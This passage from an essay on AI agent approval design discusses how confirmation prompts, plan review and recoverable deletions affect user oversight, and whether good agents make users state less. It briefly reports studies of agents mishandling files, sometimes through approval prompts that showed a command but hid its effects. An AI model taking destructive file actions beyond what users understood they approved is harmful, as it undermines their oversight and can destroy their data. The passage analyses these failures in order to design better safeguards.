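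The content of an approval prompt may matter as much as how often it appears. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval. In 31, the agent had asked for approval, but the prompt showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever the script contains.

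According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, most prompts in current products show such a command on a single line. More informative displays, such as before-and-after comparisons, usually accompany file edits or approval of a whole plan.

People seem to take plans more seriously than individual permission requests. Anthropic found that in ordinary use of Claude Code, users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Some of this difference must arise because most commands are harmless and a user may reject a good plan to change one detail, but users who reject plans this often are probably reading them.

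For the office job, a useful confirmation would appear once, before the deletion. It would list the clients and dates involved and say whether anyone could restore the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, also recommends showing whether an action is recoverable. If the harness can move the files to a bin instead of deleting them, it may be better to skip the confirmation and save the manager's attention for actions that can't be undone.

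### Whether good help teaches people to say less

One objection to all these designs is that users may stop supplying facts that a system reliably asks for or guesses correctly. They would then be worse off when the system fails, or when they move to one that doesn't ask.

Suppose a manager mentions the seven-year rule in 80% of relevant requests, and the agent catches 95% of the omissions. The job goes wrong 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of the time. After a year of relying on the agent, the manager mentions the rule in only 20% of requests, and the failure rate rises to 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%. The firm then switches to an agent that catches only 10% of omissions. The job now goes wrong 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, compared with 18% if the manager still mentioned the rule in 80% of requests.

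Losing the habit does little harm while the manager has the good agent, because even at 4% the manager is better off than a careful user of the weaker agent. The danger comes when the agent changes, which a user may not notice if the change is only a small model update like the one Yang and colleagues examined.

No study described here followed users long enough to find out whether this happens. In the trial by Pranav M R and colleagues, people who worked with the trained model gave longer answers, but the researchers didn't test whether they wrote fuller or shorter requests afterwards. People using FeedbackGPT wrote more while the aids were in front of them, but this doesn't show what they would do without the aids.

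Some indirect evidence supports the objection. People in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* checked less as their trust grew. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had at least one rule that let commands run without approval, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. However, these people gave up checks, which is different from giving less information. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

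Other evidence, from Ma and colleagues' tutoring chatbot, suggests that asking people questions can teach them to say more. But the chatbot's purpose was to teach, and it never did the task for them. When an assistant asks questions and then does the task, people might learn which facts matter, or they might come to rely on being asked.

Silent guessing is more likely than asking to have the effect that critics fear. A question at least shows the user that a fact was missing, whereas a correct guess leaves no sign that anything was. A system that guesses could reduce the risk by listing its important assumptions with the result. An agent could also save the manager's answers in a document the firm keeps, so that the next agent could find "keep client records for seven years" even if the manager forgot to say it. That would protect the firm only if the next agent read the document, and only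 for rules that somebody had already mentioned.
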